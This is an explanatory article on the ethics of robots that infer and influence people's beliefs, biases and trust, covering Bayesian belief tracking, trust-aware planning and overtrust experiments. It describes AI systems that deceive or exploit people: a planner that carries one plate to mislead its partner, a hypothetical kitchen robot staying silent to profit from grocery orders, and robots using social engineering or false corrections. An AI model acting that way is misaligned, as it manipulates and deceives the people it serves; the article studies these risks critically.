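# The Ethics of Robots That Model and Influence Human Beliefs, Biases and Trust

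## What a robot can infer about beliefs, biases and trust

Robots that work alongside people often use a human model, an internal description of a person, to predict what that person will do. Some human models cover only movement, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Others cover states that cannot be observed directly, namely what a person believes, how their choices depart from reason, and how much they trust the robot. Engineers build these models so that robots can help people who have not said exactly what they need. This raises an ethical problem because the same model also reveals where a person is easy to mislead.

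*Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a person baking a cake with the help of a household robot. The person reaches for a container they believe holds sugar, but it holds salt because a flatmate put two similar containers back in the wrong places.

Suppose the robot estimates that the person thinks the jar holds sugar, when it actually holds salt. (Here "estimate" means the robot's probabilities about a hidden state, and "belief" refers only to what the person thinks.) The robot can use the estimate only to predict the person's next action, and keep its arm out of the way as the person reaches for the left-hand jar. It can correct the belief by saying that the jar holds salt. It can leave the belief alone, perhaps because the person asked for quiet or is only moving the jar to wipe the shelf. Or it can exploit the belief. If its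 maker earns a commission on grocery orders, the robot could stay silent until the batter is ruined and then offer to order more ingredients.

A robot that leaves a person's belief alone looks identical to one that exploits it, because both keep quiet. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know what the robot's designers built it to achieve. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, points out that models of people's minds make collaboration possible and also "open the door for manipulation". His example is a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat healthily.

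### False beliefs, biases and trust

A false belief is something untrue that a person believes. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others, and roboticists also use it for programs that imitate that ability. These programs can be quite simple. In Hellou and colleagues' experiment, people watched three coloured balls go into three boxes, and an experimenter later secretly swapped two of the balls. The robot's theory of mind was a network of seven linked variables, one of which listed the six orders in which a person might think the balls lay.

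A bias is a systematic departure of a person's judgements or choices from a stated standard of rationality. The departure must be systematic because nobody can plan around a random slip, and the standard must be stated because the same choice can be a bias by one standard and a sensible preference by another. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes people who take a mug from a robot with whatever grip is most comfortable at the time, even if they must then shift their grip to put the mug on a shelf. This choice is short-sighted if the standard is comfort over the whole task. A robot with this bias in its human model can turn the mug before the handover so that the comfortable grip also works at the shelf. The person still chooses by immediate comfort but no longer has to shift their grip.

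Trust has many competing definitions. After reviewing them, Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine (or another person) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They treat reliance as the behaviour that may follow from this attitude. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Trust calibration means matching trust to the machine's real abilities, which sometimes means lowering it.

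The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on a machine where it will fail, and disuse is refusing its help where it would succeed. Misuse in this sense involves no malice, unlike in most talk about AI. Lee and See illustrate it with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. They also describe abuse, which later writers on robots mention less, where designers and managers introduce automation without regard for its effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and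 disuse, so users who rely on a machine too much or too little are not always at fault.

A robot can observe how much a person relies on it, but it has to infer how much the person trusts it. Lee and See list other factors that affect reliance, including workload, self-confidence and lack of time to switch the machine on. A driver who takes back the wheel may distrust the car or may just like driving. Any estimate of a person's trust or beliefs has to allow for such alternative explanations.

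### From a reach to a probability

The usual way to infer a hidden state from behaviour is Bayes' rule, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it according to how probable that hypothesis made the behaviour. In the kitchen example, with invented numbers, the robot's camera recorded the flatmate swapping the jars while the baker was in and out of the room. Based on where the baker was standing, the robot estimates a 60% chance that the baker saw the swap. Suppose the recipe calls for sugar, and anyone who missed the swap now believes the salt jar holds sugar. A baker who missed the swap will reach for the salt jar 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one who saw it and reaches there out of habit or carelessness. The baker then reaches for the salt jar.

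| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of this reach | Prior × chance | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the swap | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Missed the swap (false belief) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The two products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. One reach has raised the probability of a false belief from 40% to 86%. The 0.42 is also the probability that the robot gave to this reach before the hand moved, and the "predict" use requires only that number.

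This estimate is sensitive to the robot's assumptions. If habit is stronger than its designers assumed, and people who saw the swap still reach for the old place 40% of the time, the estimate drops from 86% to 60%. A worse problem is that the robot can't infer a belief from an action without knowing the person's goal. If the recipe needs salt as well as sugar and the robot has no idea which the baker wants next, it should expect a reach for the salt jar half the time, whether or not the baker saw the swap. The reach then gives the robot no information about the baker's belief, and the estimate stays at the initial 40%.

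Goals are also hard to infer, because different goals share early steps. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pancakes and muffins, which both begin with mixing batter. Its robot runs the same Bayesian update over a fixed list of possible goals, but it also plans several moves ahead to bring the person to a "critical decision point", where people with different goals would act differently. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The method assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout. It also makes the distinction between prediction and influence in the kitchen example less clear, because the robot influences people in order to predict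 them.

The numbers in the third column of the table, called likelihoods, largely determine what the robot infers. Dragan calculates them by assuming that people are approximately rational, so that the probability of an action rises exponentially with the reward it brings the person. If the right jar is worth 2.2 units more than the wrong one to a baker who knows which is which, that baker is about nine times as likely to pick it (e to the power 2.2 is roughly 9), which gives the 90% and 10% above. Hellou and colleagues trained their network on simulated interactions. *AutoToM* (2025) gives a language model a person's goal and belief, asks whether a given action is likely or unlikely, and adds that actions inconsistent with the belief are very unlikely. That last instruction suits deliberate action, but it would lead the model to misread a baker who knows where the sugar is and reaches for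 the old spot anyway.

### Planning when part of the situation is a person's mind

To choose actions based on an estimate, many researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when part of the situation cannot be seen directly. ("Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.) In the kitchen, the hidden state is whether the baker knows about the swap, and the observations are reaches, glances and remarks. A model of change gives the likely effect of each action on the state. For example, an announcement about the salt will probably turn a false belief into a true one. The reward is a number that scores outcomes. The plan is a rule that picks an action for every estimate the robot might reach, to maximize reward over the whole task and not just at the next step.

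Suppose a spoiled cake scores −10 points and an interruption scores −1. With the estimate at 86%, silence scores −8.6 on average. Speaking scores −1 if the baker always accepts the correction, so the robot speaks. But in the experiment by Hellou and colleagues, only 8 of 50 people accepted the correction. At that rate, speaking prevents an average loss of about 1.4 points (10 × 0.86 × 0.16) and loses 1 point for the interruption, so it is only slightly better than silence. Suppose instead that the cake doesn't affect the score and each grocery order that follows a ruined batter earns 2 points. Silence then earns 1.7 points on average and a successful correction earns nothing, so the best plan is to let the baker carry on. The inference and the planning method are the same in both cases.

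In these examples the robot only decides whether to act on an existing belief. A planner can also try to change a person's mental state. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a POMDP in which the hidden state is a person's trust, which the robot's successes and failures raise or lower. When the robot clears a table with a wary partner, it takes the plastic bottles first and leaves the wine glass until it estimates that the partner trusts it enough that they will probably not intervene. Chen and colleagues describe one purpose of the robot's actions as to "reveal and change" trust so that later actions earn more reward. The algorithm treats an increase in trust the same way as a bottle moved to a tray, as a change of state valued by the reward that tends to follow.

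A robot can use a person's biases to influence them in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) describes a planner that can briefly change how impatient a person is, meaning how steeply they discount later rewards. The planner gains reward when the person reaches the goal, and loses reward when the person gives up and each time it intervenes. Its aim is benign, but the mathematics would also allow a harmful one.

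In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) describe a less benign case. A person and a robot set a table over two turns. Either can bring up to two plates a turn, but they cannot both carry at once. Each scores a point for every plate that ends up on the table and loses points for the plates it carries. The loss each turn is an effort figure multiplied by the square of the number of plates carried. The effort figure is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. If the person knew the robot's figure, the robot would bring two plates on both turns, scoring 2.4 while the person scored 4.

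The person does not know the robot's effort figure and has to learn it by watching. A robot that ignored its audience would stop at one plate only if its effort figure lay between 1/3 and 1, because below 1/3 the second plate is worth the effort. So the robot brings one plate. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it, with an average guess of 2/3, and brings two plates on the next turn. The robot's score rises to 2.8, the person's falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of a possible four.

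Losey and Sadigh gave the planner an ordinary reward and included the person's belief about the robot in the state. The misleading action resulted from the optimisation, without anyone instructing the robot to mislead. The robot doesn't fool a person who starts out fairly sure that it finds carrying easy and who allows for the possibility that it is performing. With such a person, it goes back to bringing all four plates. "Trust" here is also narrower than in Lee and See. It means assuming that the robot acts only to complete its own task, and not to influence whoever is watching. Losey and Sadigh see a good use for such behaviour in assistive robots, which could use it to involve people who have come to rely on them too much.

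According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a system has an incentive to change a person's state whenever its actions can affect that state and the state can in turn affect its reward. The system may not act on this incentive, since it may have too little data, training or capacity to find the opportunity. Planning over a longer period gives it more chances. Designers can limit what the system is able to do, penalise influence, or have the system plan as if its outputs had no effect on some part of the person. The last remedy can also discourage helpful speech, since a kitchen robot that plans as if speech never alters beliefs has no reason to mention the salt.

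### Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is influence that gives a person reasons or evidence to weigh. Carroll and colleagues add that the person generally knows about the attempt. For example, a robot is using persuasion when it tells a baker, "That jar holds salt. Your flatmate swapped the jars this morning." The baker can taste the contents to check.

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the idea as a way to help people make better choices. A robot that moves the sugar to the front of the shelf is nudging. Some nudges only inform people, while others make use of a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told it has a 90% survival rate than if told it has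 a 10% fatality rate. Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms turn a nudge into manipulation.

Deception is causing a false belief, though this definition is contested, including over whether the deceiver must intend to cause it. Deception doesn't require words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* mentions someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and the single plate works similarly. Whether silence can be deception is also disputed. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count letting a person go on believing something false as deception. By that definition, a kitchen robot that recognised the person's mistake and kept quiet would be deceiving them, whatever its motive. Narrower definitions require the deceiver to do something that produces or sustains the belief.

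Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. This too is a working definition, and philosophers dispute it at least as much. Some accounts define manipulation as getting around reason, some as trickery, and some as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each has trouble with familiar cases. Nagging, for instance, hides nothing and tricks nobody, yet many people would call it manipulative. The robot with the grocery commission is hard to classify for a different reason, because it profits from a false belief it did not create, without lying to or pressuring anyone.

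## People who followed a faulty robot during a fire alarm

A robot that estimates trust could warn people who trust it too much, but this is only worth doing if overtrust is a real problem. The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a simulated fire. Roboticists have good reason to want people to follow a robot out of a burning building. Wagner notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, and that many die where crowds get stuck, as in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. A robot that sent some of the crowd to another exit could save lives if it directed them correctly.

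*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot guide they had just seen make mistakes.

### The staged fire

The robot had a red base on four wheels, a lit sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot", and two arms holding illuminated wands. A hidden researcher controlled it. For Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed the robot to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The robot led some volunteers there efficiently, but took others into the wrong room first and circled twice before going on to the right one.

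While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot lit up and pointing towards a back exit that the volunteer had not used. Exit signs marked the entrance the volunteer had come in through, but not the back exit.

The main experiment had 26 participants, 13 with the efficient guide and 13 with the one that got lost. All 26 followed the robot. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people started, but the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two others stayed in the conference room. The 100% result therefore covers only the people who left the room and chose a direction.

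Another 16 people took part in three follow-up variants. In the first, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. The second, with five people, used an immobilised robot. In the third, with six people, the robot gave wrong directions during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in, but most of them still did not go back out the way they had come.

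In BTPM NPR's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stood beside it, and three went to the front door and asked what was going on. Everyone in the main experiment followed, so all five exceptions came from the variants, where 11 of 16 people followed. The groups are too small to show which kind of failure mattered most, but the researchers wrote that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that stopped people from following.

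Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to misdirect people.

### Whether following the robot was trust

The result surprised the researchers because people in their earlier online experiments had been less likely to follow a robot after it failed. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes a computer maze in which participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. When the participant's character would survive only by getting out in time, 50% fewer participants chose to follow the robot after it had failed once. A later version had almost the same plot as the staged fire, and far fewer people followed the robot in the emergency if it had earlier got lost on the way to a meeting.

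The team's model of trust predicts this drop. It calculates the risk of relying on a robot by multiplying what the person would lose if the robot failed by the probability that it will fail. People rely on the robot when that risk is below the amount they will accept. As an invented example, suppose a person would lose 100 points by taking a wrong turn in a real fire. If they think the robot has a 5% chance of failing, the risk is 5. After watching it go round in circles, they might raise their estimate to 50%, which raises the risk to 50.

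The same arithmetic could simply explain why people in the building followed the robot anyway. If they took the fire for a drill, a wrong turn would mean losing perhaps one point for wasted time, and the risk would be only 0.5. Even someone with a very low opinion of the robot could follow it at that level of risk. Participants did give the emergency low scores for realism. Some explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. However, Wagner and colleagues report that people followed the robot whether or not they had found the experiment realistic. Ethics rules prevent researchers from putting participants in real danger, so no laboratory experiment can fully settle whether people followed because they doubted the emergency was real.

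Participants may also have seen no alternative. Few noticed the exit sign, and many looked almost entirely at the robot. In the maze, the software let people choose whether to have a guide, so it was obvious that they could refuse. Wagner and colleagues define trust as requiring the person to recognise that they have a choice, and they accept that it is "open to debate" whether the people in the smoke were trusting the robot. Taking an unfamiliar exit was not foolish either, since the smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, and in the main experiment the robot was pointing to a real way out.

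Wagner and colleagues also cite research showing that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. People might have followed a person with a megaphone just as readily as they followed the robot. None of the variants of the experiment replaced the robot with a human guide or a lit arrow, which would have shown how much the robot contributed.

People may also have trusted the university. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including politeness and a belief that participants had to follow the robot to complete the study. Asking participants whether they trusted the robot did not settle the question. Although 81% said that following it meant they did, Wagner and colleagues thought people had inferred their attitude from what they had just done.

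The experiment is good evidence that people will rely on a robot that has recently failed. It is weaker evidence of overtrust, because several other attitudes would also have led them to follow the robot down the hallway.

### A dormitory door and a gambling robot

An experiment at Harvard avoids the problem of trust in the experimenters, because participants did not know they were being studied. For *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two student dormitories. A hidden operator had it ask people who came by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning them about thieves who got in that way. The robot carried a camera and had no way to prove it was allowed in.

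The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, some alone and some in groups of two to five. In some trials the robot asked to be let out instead of in. In others it carried a box of cookies branded as Robot Grub, a made-up delivery company.

| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, to be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, to be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
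| Robot with cookies, to be let in | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone refused to help the plain robot, which is easy to miss in summaries that give only the higher figures. Only 19% helped it, compared with 76% when the robot carried a box of cookies. People who met the plain robot often said they could not tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the robot with cookies thought it was delivering them. People seem to have been influenced more by the robot's plausible purpose than by any general trust in robots.

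In 13 of the 15 trials where someone mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, people let it through. In the other trials, they did so about half the time. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078). In some of the 15 trials, people mentioned a bomb only in the interview afterwards, when a researcher asked about their concerns, so they may not have suspected one when they decided whether to let the robot through.

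Booth and colleagues define every successful entry as overtrust rather than testing whether it was. One student let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. People also hold doors for other people, and Booth and colleagues cite a report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The researchers did not send a human stranger to the same dormitories, so they cannot say whether students trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person. The students' reasons may not matter to a security guard, since the robot got in either way, but they matter a great deal for a robot that is supposed to detect overtrust, because it should respond differently to courtesy and curiosity.

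In both of these experiments the robot made a single request. Alexander Aroyo and other researchers went further in 2018 with a robot that used social engineering, the psychological manipulation that fraudsters use to get people to act against their own interests. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes how the team adapted an established social engineering method for a robot. The robot obtained sensitive personal information from participants, got them to follow its suggestions, and induced them to gamble money. Losing money does real harm, unlike artificial smoke. But some people like to gamble, so a bet is evidence of overtrust only if the person would have declined it without the robot's encouragement.

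The same review describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues that separates trust from reliance more clearly. A robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. The erratic behaviour lowered participants' ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not affect their willingness to do what it asked. Their attitude had changed in the right direction, so they did not overtrust the robot in Lee and See's sense, but they still complied. A robot that judged their trust by their compliance would have overestimated it.

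### Errors that made people wary

More recent experiments have found that mistakes can reduce a robot's influence as well as its ratings. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others. The researchers measured participants' brain activity with a forehead sensor, their levels of the hormone oxytocin, the trust they reported and how far the robot influenced their decisions.

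Errors reduced both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive. Oxytocin has a reputation for promoting bonding, but it unexpectedly rose when an expressive robot made errors, and the people with the highest levels trusted the robot least and took its advice least often. If this holds up, a friendly manner does not protect a faulty robot from suspicion. The result also suggests that engineers should be careful about using bodily signals to estimate trust, since a robot that interpreted high oxytocin as trust would have been wrong.

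Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, found a similarly sharp drop in trust after a four-legged robot failed. The robot helped 30 people with two tasks based on construction work, fetching foam bricks for a wall and counting the bricks left in storage. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, which restored 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second. Most of the recovery was in people's ratings of its communication, while their view of its competence recovered only in part.

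Neither experiment involved an alarm or an escape route, so neither replicates the staged fire, whose main result rests on 26 people in one building. Still, they make it hard to argue that people forgive robots every error. One possible explanation for the differing findings is that people trust a robot less on the task where it made errors, but not on a different task. Pepper lost influence over decisions after giving bad advice on them, whereas people followed the guide robot in the staged fire after it had got lost on an errand. The online office evacuation does not fit this explanation, because an error on the way to a meeting made people less willing to follow the robot during the emergency. The results may differ because of whether someone asks people to choose.

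### Detecting overtrust or designing it out

Wagner and colleagues argue that a robot should detect when people trust it to do things it cannot do, and should try to dissuade them from taking the risk. Their example is a powered exoskeleton for children who have difficulty moving. In a survey of parents, whose children were on average under nine, most expected their child to use the device for activities such as running, jumping or climbing, and 62% said they would typically or completely trust the child to handle risky situations. A warning in the manual would not help much once a child was climbing, but a device that detected the child starting to climb could stop or call an adult. Similarly, a car could check whether its driver is paying attention, as some already do.

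Aroyo and colleagues quote a definition in which a person overtrusts a robot when they underestimate how much they could lose, how likely the robot is to fail, or both. To recognize overtrust, a robot would need to estimate what the person believes about each. It would also need an accurate estimate of its own chance of failing, to compare with the person's.

Wagner and colleagues built a robot that could recognise when a partner was trusting it in an investment game. The robot could give the partner up to four chips, the investment tripled in value, and the partner decided how much to return. At one point a partner returned everything, which put them at risk if the robot did not respond generously. The robot checked whether the partner would do best if it repaid their trust and worst if it did not, with a safe option in between. The payoffs fit this pattern, so the robot treated the partner's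 move as trust and raised its investment. Each side then earned six chips a round, compared with four for the robot and two for the partner without this ability. But the partner was an experimenter in a series of costumes, following a fixed script, so the robot only had to recognise a signal designed for it.

Inferring what people believe is harder in the fire alarm case. People followed the robot whether it had guided them well or badly before, so a robot that saw someone walk towards the back exit could not tell whether they trusted it too much, thought the fire was a drill or had not seen the sign. It would need other evidence, such as where they looked or what they said when asked.

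In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) argue that designers should work out the minimum level of trust a robot needs to do its job safely, and avoid "over-design" that invites more. Because trust is a state of the user's mind, they think trying to increase it interferes with how people form their wills. Engineers can instead measure and improve trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot. Aroyo and colleagues similarly want designers to counteract people's tendency to see human qualities in robots.

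The experiments give this approach some support. According to Booth and colleagues, several people in the staged fire said the lit sign had made the robot seem legitimate, and in the dormitories a branded box of cookies quadrupled the rate at which individuals let the robot in. Designers can remove a sign or a logo without collecting any information about users, whereas an estimate of who trusts the robot too much could be misused. Making a robot look less capable also shapes beliefs, but it treats everyone alike and anyone can inspect it.

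But a modest appearance cannot adapt to circumstances. People might not follow a rescue robot with no sign and a hesitant manner even when it is heading for the only safe exit. The robot that got lost also looked exactly like the one that found its way, so no single appearance could have suited both.

A robot can deal with part of this problem without modelling anyone. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that a robot needs to tell people when it has made an error, or when people nearby expect something it cannot do. The second requires a model of what people expect, but for the first the robot only has to monitor its own performance and report a fault to everyone present. Reporting faults is less ambitious than modelling people's beliefs, and less drastic than having a robot fail on purpose to lower their trust.

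It is uncertain whether people would listen to a warning, since some followed the guide robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Timing may matter. Wagner reports simulated evacuations in which a robot took a roundabout route, then tried to regain people's trust with an apology, a promise or an excuse, such as that its programmers had given it the wrong map. About 23% trusted it when the message came soon after the mistake, and about 70% when it came just before they chose an exit. A warning might also work better just before that choice, but the experiment tested messages that raised trust, not warnings.

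## A robot that tells people they are mistaken

In the staged fire, people followed a robot that had given them good reason to doubt it. But a baker may not believe a kitchen robot that warns them about the salt. Hellou and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot correctly tells them they are wrong.

### Three balls and a hidden swap

Participants worked with Pepper, the same humanoid model that Ayaz and colleagues used, in a laboratory at the University of Manchester. Each participant picked one of six slips of paper, which gave an order for a red, a green and a blue ball. Pepper had to work out this order from the participant's requests. The participant watched the balls go into their three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire while the experimenter made the secret swap.

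Suppose the boxes held red, green and blue balls from left to right, and the experimenter swapped red and green. The participant's slip lists the order green, blue, red. When they ask for the green ball, Pepper points to the left-hand box, which now holds it. The participant remembers it in the middle and says no. With 50 of the participants, Pepper then explained that they were mistaken, and they could accept or dismiss the correction. With the other 48, Pepper went along with the mistaken request. In this example, if the participant gets their way, Pepper goes to the red ball first and ends up with the order red, blue, green.

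Pepper's network is a Bayesian network, in which conditional probabilities link the variables. Its seven variables are the real order of the balls, the order the person believes they are in, the ball requested, Pepper's last gesture, its next action, the person's yes or no, and what the person will believe after a correction. When the believed order differs from the real one, the network can select "correct belief" as the next action instead of pointing to a box. If the person accepts the correction, the variable for what they will believe changes to the real order.

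Every participant had seen the balls go in and none had seen the swap, so Pepper's network could start with an accurate account of their beliefs and had little to infer. The experiment is therefore a better test of how people respond to a correction than of whether a robot can tell when they need one.

### Why most people refused

Of 50 people, 42 rejected Pepper's correction and ended up with the same kind of wrong order as the people whose robot had simply complied.

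The two groups also gave the robot similar ratings for trust, warmth, competence and discomfort. Hellou and colleagues had expected people to attribute more of a mind to the robot that corrected them, but they found no difference in this either. They also asked participants whether the robot had taken their initial belief into account. A person picked at random from one group was exactly as likely to have given the higher rating as a person picked at random from the other.

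These results do not rule out a small benefit. A study with two groups of about 49 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Hellou and colleagues say their sample could detect a difference of 0.25, but that would take about 250 people in each group. Their figures imply a difference of about 0.16 in trust in the robot's performance, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so correcting people could still modestly raise or lower their trust in a robot.

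The eight people who accepted the correction rated the robot's moral trustworthiness about 1.7 points higher than those who refused it. Hellou and colleagues suggest that a successful correction may increase moral trust, but people who already trusted the robot may have been more willing to accept the correction. Those who accepted it often said they did so because they believed technology is precise, a belief they presumably held before they met Pepper.

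Some of those who refused said they were "surprised and suspicious", and others trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several wanted a fuller explanation of what might have happened. Hellou and colleagues propose having Pepper say that it saw the experimenter swap the red and green balls during the questionnaire.

Refusing the correction may have been reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant is 95% sure the green ball is still in the middle box and thinks Pepper is right about such things 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the correction should lower their confidence only to 83%. They should change their mind only if they think Pepper is right more than 95% of the time. An explanation could help by giving them reason to doubt their memory as well as to believe the robot.

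Outside a laboratory, participants could also have looked in the box. The researchers had to exclude one participant who opened the boxes early. The high refusal rate comes from people who had to choose between their own memory and what a robot told them, with no way to check and nothing to lose.

### Robots that appeared to read minds

Other researchers have reported that theory of mind makes people trust a robot more, even after it makes errors. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, ran a guessing game with 123 visitors to a festival in Barcelona. The robot guessed when a book came out, using hints from the participant and a second player, an actor who always lied. In some conditions the robot said it believed the actor had given a wrong answer on purpose, and in others it missed the lie. It then gave either the right date or a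 wrong one. Afterwards, participants rated its reliability on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robot's behaviour | Right date | Wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the lie | 4.88 | 3.75 |
| Missed the lie | 4.50 | 2.59 |

Detecting the lie raised the ratings, and getting the date wrong lowered them by about twice as much. Rossi and colleagues conclude that people considered a robot that detected the lie but got the date wrong more reliable than one that missed the lie but got the date right. Their averages contradict this, since the first robot scored 3.75 and the second 4.50.

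Theory of mind also had no significant effect on what people did. In the last round, participants chose between two dates, and the robot told everyone that their answer was wrong, even when it was right. About 76% changed their answer, including some who had been right. Participants who had guessed correctly said afterwards that they felt deceived and resented it.

Most people at the festival accepted a correction that the robot gave whether or not it was true, while most people in Manchester refused a true one. The difference makes sense if both groups were weighing the robot's word against what they already knew. Someone guessing between two dates starts out about 50% sure, so any adviser who does better than chance should change their mind. The participants in Manchester had seen the balls themselves, so they had more reason to trust their own answer.

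A hidden experimenter controlled the festival robot, and its apparent insight into the actor's mind was scripted. The results therefore show how people react to a robot that seems to understand others, but not whether a robot could understand them by itself. Hellou and colleagues make the same criticism of *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022), which compared three robot personas in an online maze. One persona was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms and one imitated theory of mind. The imitation brought people's trust and decisions closer to what the robot could actually do. This benefit, called trust calibration, is different from the higher ratings at the festival, where seeming perceptive improved people's ratings of even a robot that made mistakes.

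### Asking before acting

In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) built a more ambitious belief tracker and tested it online with 110 people. Participants saw where a ball and a teddy bear lay in a simulated room. Fog then covered the room and the toys changed places. After the swap, a simulated robot asked whether to tidy away the toy on the left or the right first.

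The tracker estimates both what the person wants and what they believe. At each step it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each arrangement of the toys the person might have in mind. The update depends on how likely the toys were to move that way and on what the person has been able to see since. The model is hierarchical because it breaks the tidying into smaller jobs, such as collecting the ball and delivering it, and learns a plan for each.

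In one demonstration, the robot finds the teddy bear where the user expected the ball and says so. The user asks it to try the other location, and the model infers that the user now knows about the swap. In another demonstration, the user tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it anyway. The model infers that the user still believes this toy is the ball and only realizes the mistake on seeing the robot hold the bear. This is plausible, but a user who had understood and no longer cared which toy the robot picked up first would have given the same instruction.

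The experiment compared four robots. One explained the swap and asked whether to pick up this toy or go to the other place. Another explained the swap and carried on without asking. A third went where the person had sent it and said it was picking up the object they had suggested, although a different toy was now there. The fourth ignored both the person's choice and their mistake.

People found the two robots that explained the swap more transparent, meaning easier to understand and predict, than the two that did not. For trust, the only significant difference was between the robot that explained and carried on and the robot that ignored everything. After a correction for the six possible comparisons between robots, that difference would hold for moral trust but not for trust in performance. With about 27 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. Still, it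 gives no good evidence that having a robot ask before it acts would reduce people's trust in it.

### Who decides after a warning

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for their own good without their consent. Telling a baker that the jar holds salt is hardly paternalistic, because they can ignore the information, but taking the jar away is. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), in which someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, Mill allows a bystander to pull them back, since they do not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the bystander should only warn them. A household robot usually has time to speak and is rarely certain, so by Mill's reasoning it should usually warn people and leave the decision to them.

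Even to warn someone, a robot must correctly identify a mistake. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which one actor put a toy in a box and another moved it. If the first actor was out of the room during the move and came back to the old box, the robot was supposed to point to the toy. If the first actor had watched the move and still went to the old box, the robot was supposed to conclude that they did not want the toy. The actor went to the same place in both cases, but a robot that corrected them in the second would be treating a preference as an error.

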